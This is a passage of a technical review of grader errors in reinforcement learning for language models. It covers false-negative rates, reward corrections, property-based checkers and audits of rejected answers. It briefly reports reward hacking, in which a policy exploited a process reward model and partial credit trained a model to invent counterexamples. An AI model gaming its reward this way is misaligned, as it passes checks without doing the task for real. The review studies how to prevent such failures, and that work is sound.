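The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of this comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. Most of the 1.6-point gain comes from the AMC, where the model improved by four questions out of 83, judging by the percentages. These figures may understate the benefit because Xu and colleagues graded the other three tests with Prime Verifier, so a model that had learned to write correct answers in forms that only TinyV accepts would get no credit for them.

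Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. Results from Huang and colleagues show why this rate matters. In their data, a judge that guessed at random had a precision of 17%, so about 17 of every 100 responses that Math-Verify rejected were correct. The general judge accepted about 8 of those 17 and about 4 of the 83 wrong ones. Adding the judge therefore halved the false-negative rate, from about 7% to 3.5%, but raised the false-positive rate by about 5 points, so the combined grader had a slightly lower J than Math-Verify alone.

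Yet the policy trained with this judge did better. One likely reason is that J treats errors as random, whereas wrong rejections cluster on certain problems. Rescuing a few correct answers can give the policy a signal from problems that previously gave it none. (The figures are also averages over four datasets. On DeepScaleR, the one used for training, the gain and loss in J roughly cancel.)

A more cautious design uses the second grader only when the first rejects every response in a group. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a process reward model this way and avoided the exploitation seen when such a model supplied the whole reward. This would help when the only correct response in a group is unusual, but not when the grader accepts seven correct responses and rejects the eighth, which is the case where GRPO's penalty is largest.

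Developers can also avoid wrong rejections by training only on problems whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues trained the same two models on 5,000 such problems from DeepScaleR. The models scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower on HardVerify-Math than when trained with the same checker on harder-to-check problems. The two training sets differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that leaving out hard-to-check problems lowers performance.

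### Correcting the update for a known error rate

Another approach keeps the grader's verdicts but changes how the training algorithm uses them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such corrections. The "backward" correction uses both error rates to turn the observed reward into an unbiased estimate of the true one. This estimate becomes erratic when J is small because the correction magnifies a weak signal. The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate, f.

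A simple choice of weights shows why one rate can be enough. Suppose the algorithm gives every accepted response a weight of f and every rejected one a weight of −(1 − f). The grader accepts a correct response with probability 1 − f and rejects it with probability f, so its average weight is

(1 − f) · f − f · (1 − f) = 0

An incorrect response has an average weight of −(1 − f − FPR), which is −J. On average, training then makes incorrect responses less likely without directly changing the probability of correct ones. Since the probabilities add up to one, correct responses become more likely. As long as J is positive, the false-positive rate affects the size of the update but not its direction.

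The developer still has to estimate f. Cai and colleagues do this during training by sending some rejected responses (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi) to a small language model. They use the share it marks correct to estimate how many correct responses the checker has rejected in total, and then to estimate f.

As mentioned earlier, the forward correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real graders, it improved on ordinary training by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues used a related correction with reward models as graders and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. They estimated the error rates from a labelled set of answers, which someone has to prepare.

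These corrections probably help by changing the size of the updates, for example relative to the KL penalty. If errors are random, an ordinary update that subtracts the group average already points in the right direction on average, as explained earlier. The algorithm has to apply the correction after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because that division would cancel any simple rescaling of the rewards.

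A correction based on the average error rate can't remove a bias against one style. Take the earlier example of a grader that accepts every correct response in the usual style and rejects half of those in an unusual one. If 20% of correct responses are unusual, the average false-negative rate is 10%, so the forward weights are 0.1 for accepted responses and −0.9 for rejected ones. A correct response in the usual style then always gets 0.1, while one in the unusual style gets an average of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.4. The gap between the styles is 0.5, the same as without the correction. The improvement from 20.4 to 31.2 doesn't contradict this, because it measures the model's performance, not which formats it kept.

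Adjusting rewards using a separate error rate for each style could remove the bias. In this example, giving 2 points instead of 1 for each accepted response in the unusual style would make the average reward the same for both styles. But the training program would have to recognise the style, and wrong answers in that style would also get 2 points if the grader accepted them. No multiplier can help if the grader rejects every response in the style.

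Corrections based on average error rates can also fail when the errors depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction did not help in the experiment that used the model's own wrong answers as references, even with the true error rates. The only remedy that worked was to check the references again.

### Checking the required property

On some tasks, a program can test directly whether an answer does what the task requires. The grader then needs no reference answer, and a correct answer passes even if it is unusual.

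Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, applied this idea to disproving false statements. They took true theorems and removed one condition from each. A much simpler example than theirs is the theorem that the product of two odd numbers is odd. Removing the condition that the second number is odd makes the statement false, and a model can disprove it with 3 and 2, 5 and 8, or countless other pairs. The grader checks that the example meets the remaining conditions and breaks the conclusion, without comparing it with a stored example or considering how the model found it.

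Zouak and colleagues audited 177 of the grader's decisions on real model output. Two of the 101 examples it had accepted were invalid, and two of the 76 it had rejected were valid. Wrong rejections were 2.6% of all rejections, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 1% to 9%. If the sample has the same mix as the model's output, the false-negative rate is about 2%. A single author made these judgements, and the study did not compare the grader with one that uses references.

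Writing the checks takes most of the effort. Each statement needed its own program, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. Of 18,262 candidate statements, 4,707, or about a quarter, ended up with a working program. Once written, a check takes a median of 132 milliseconds to run.

Property checking also rejects some answers because of their format. The model had to give its example as a line of Python, and only 42% of its responses could run before training, compared with about 95% after. Every prompt briefly described the expected kind of Python object, which is an easy way to prevent such rejections in any task where the format matters.

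The same study tested partial credit, an alternative to rejecting an answer outright. One model earned credit for each condition its example met, and another earned a reward only for a complete counterexample. Both solved 50% of the test problems. But when the researchers gave them true theorems in the same format, the model trained with partial credit recognised only 34% as true, compared with 65% for the other model. Partial credit had apparently trained it to produce an example even when no counterexample exists.

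Property checks suit tasks where a program can confirm the result, such as solving an equation, colouring a graph or finding a route. They help little with medical advice or proofs written in ordinary language. They also can't fix a bad scoring rule, such as one that gives zero to a justified "I don't know".

### Testing a grader on varied answers

Before training, a developer can test the grader on rewritten reference answers, as Xin did. The test runs on ordinary processors and gives a separate false-negative rate for each kind of answer, which shows what to repair. The text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project rejected 35.1% of rewritten square roots, while Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration rejected 0.2%. The normaliser rejected only 4.4% of answers with changes to spaces and punctuation, which Math-Verify often rejected.

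Since different checkers fail on different answers, a training program could choose a checker based on the answer's form. Xin's follow-up study tried this with several sets of rules and a small judge. The combination graded only 55.6% of the labelled responses, and agreed with the human labels on 97.1% of those. Xin used the same labels to choose the best grader for each form and to measure accuracy, so performance on new responses would probably be somewhat lower.

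Developers can test how a grader handles form by giving it rewritten answers. To test whether it rejects valid methods, they need complete solutions that solve the problem in different ways. These can come from people, several models or the policy before training. RubricCraft compares such attempts to find unfair criteria, and the same idea would work for marking schemes and software tests.

A repaired grader must still reject wrong work. The software studies discussed earlier showed that loosening a test can let through patches that miss a related bug. A developer can guard against this by testing each change to the grader on two collections, one of varied correct solutions and one of wrong solutions, including some that are nearly right. The change is adopted only if more of the correct solutions pass and none of the wrong ones do. In mathematics, the wrong solutions should include answers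 that are off by one, since a checker with a loose tolerance may accept them.

Changes meant to reduce wrong acceptances also need to be checked for whether they add wrong rejections. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote stricter tests for programming tasks whose existing tests had accepted wrong patches. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the original developers' fix.

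### What the reward record cannot reveal

Watching a grader's rewards during training can't reveal its mistakes, though it would take less work, because the rewards don't contain the necessary information. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove this for wrong acceptances in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). They consider a complete record of training, with every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so the record would be the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong, and no program could tell the two cases apart from the record alone.

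Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong is not enough to identify which ones. For any accepted response and any method of labelling it from the record, the label is wrong at least half the time under some possible truth consistent with the record. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment based on the record alone, including a penalty on how far the policy moves from its starting model, can guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without making correct responses rarer.

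The analysis assumes that the grader never rejects a correct response, so it doesn't directly cover wrong rejections, but its basic argument still applies to them. If the grader gives a solution zero, training proceeds identically whether the solution was wrong or correct but unusual. A rising reward, a falling rejection rate or the disappearance of a style therefore can't show which kind of solution the grader was rejecting. A reward for variety can't show this either if it depends on the grader's verdict.

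Developers know more than the training record contains. If a checker rejects every answer that ends in a full stop, a person can see that something is wrong, because a full stop doesn't change a number's value. This knowledge helps with notation but much less with an unfamiliar proof, where someone has to work through the argument. Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, in which an outside source labels some accepted responses as correct or incorrect. In their experiments with a language model, training with these labels reduced wrong acceptances and increased correct responses. A comparable method for wrong rejections would audit rejected responses instead.

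### Auditing rejections by solution style

A useful audit starts with a random sample of rejected responses from several points in training. Sampling only at the end can miss the problem, because by then the policy may have stopped producing the kind of response the grader rejects. Reviewers decide whether each response is correct without knowing the grader's verdict, then sort the correct ones by notation, length, method or whatever else might affect the grader.

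To calculate false-negative rates, the reviewers also need to know how many correct responses the grader accepted in each style. Suppose at one point in training the grader has accepted 6,000 responses, all correct, and rejected 4,000. Reviewers examine 400 of the rejections and find that 27 are correct.

| Style | Accepted | Correct responses found among 400 rejections | Estimated wrong rejections | False-negative rate |
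|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5,700 | 12 | 120 | 2% |
| Unusual | 300 | 15 | 150 | 33% |
| All | 6,000 | 27 | 270 | 4% |

The grader rejects a third of correct responses in the unusual style, although its overall rate of 4% suggests a good grader. The estimate for that style depends on only 15 responses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 45%, but even 22% is far enough above 4% to show a bias. For a rarer style, reviewers would have to examine more rejections or search specifically for responses in that style.

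Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Separate rates for each style would require more labelling, but the amount is manageable. Reviewing 400 rejections at each of five points in training means labelling 2,000 responses, less than half the number people labelled for Xin's follow-up study. Short answers are quick to check, but long proofs need experts. A strong judge could make a first pass if people check a sample of its decisions, including responses it marks wrong. The judge should be different from the grader, because one with the same bias would confirm the grader's mistakes.

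The reviewers should also note how the grader scored the other responses in each group. A developer who wants to preserve different methods should first fix wrong rejections in groups where the grader accepted other responses, because only those rejections push the policy away from a correct solution.

If a style becomes too rare to sample, an audit of the policy's outputs can no longer measure how the grader treats it. Developers can still check whether the grader rejects the style if they save correct solutions in each style before training begins and run them through the grader at every audit.
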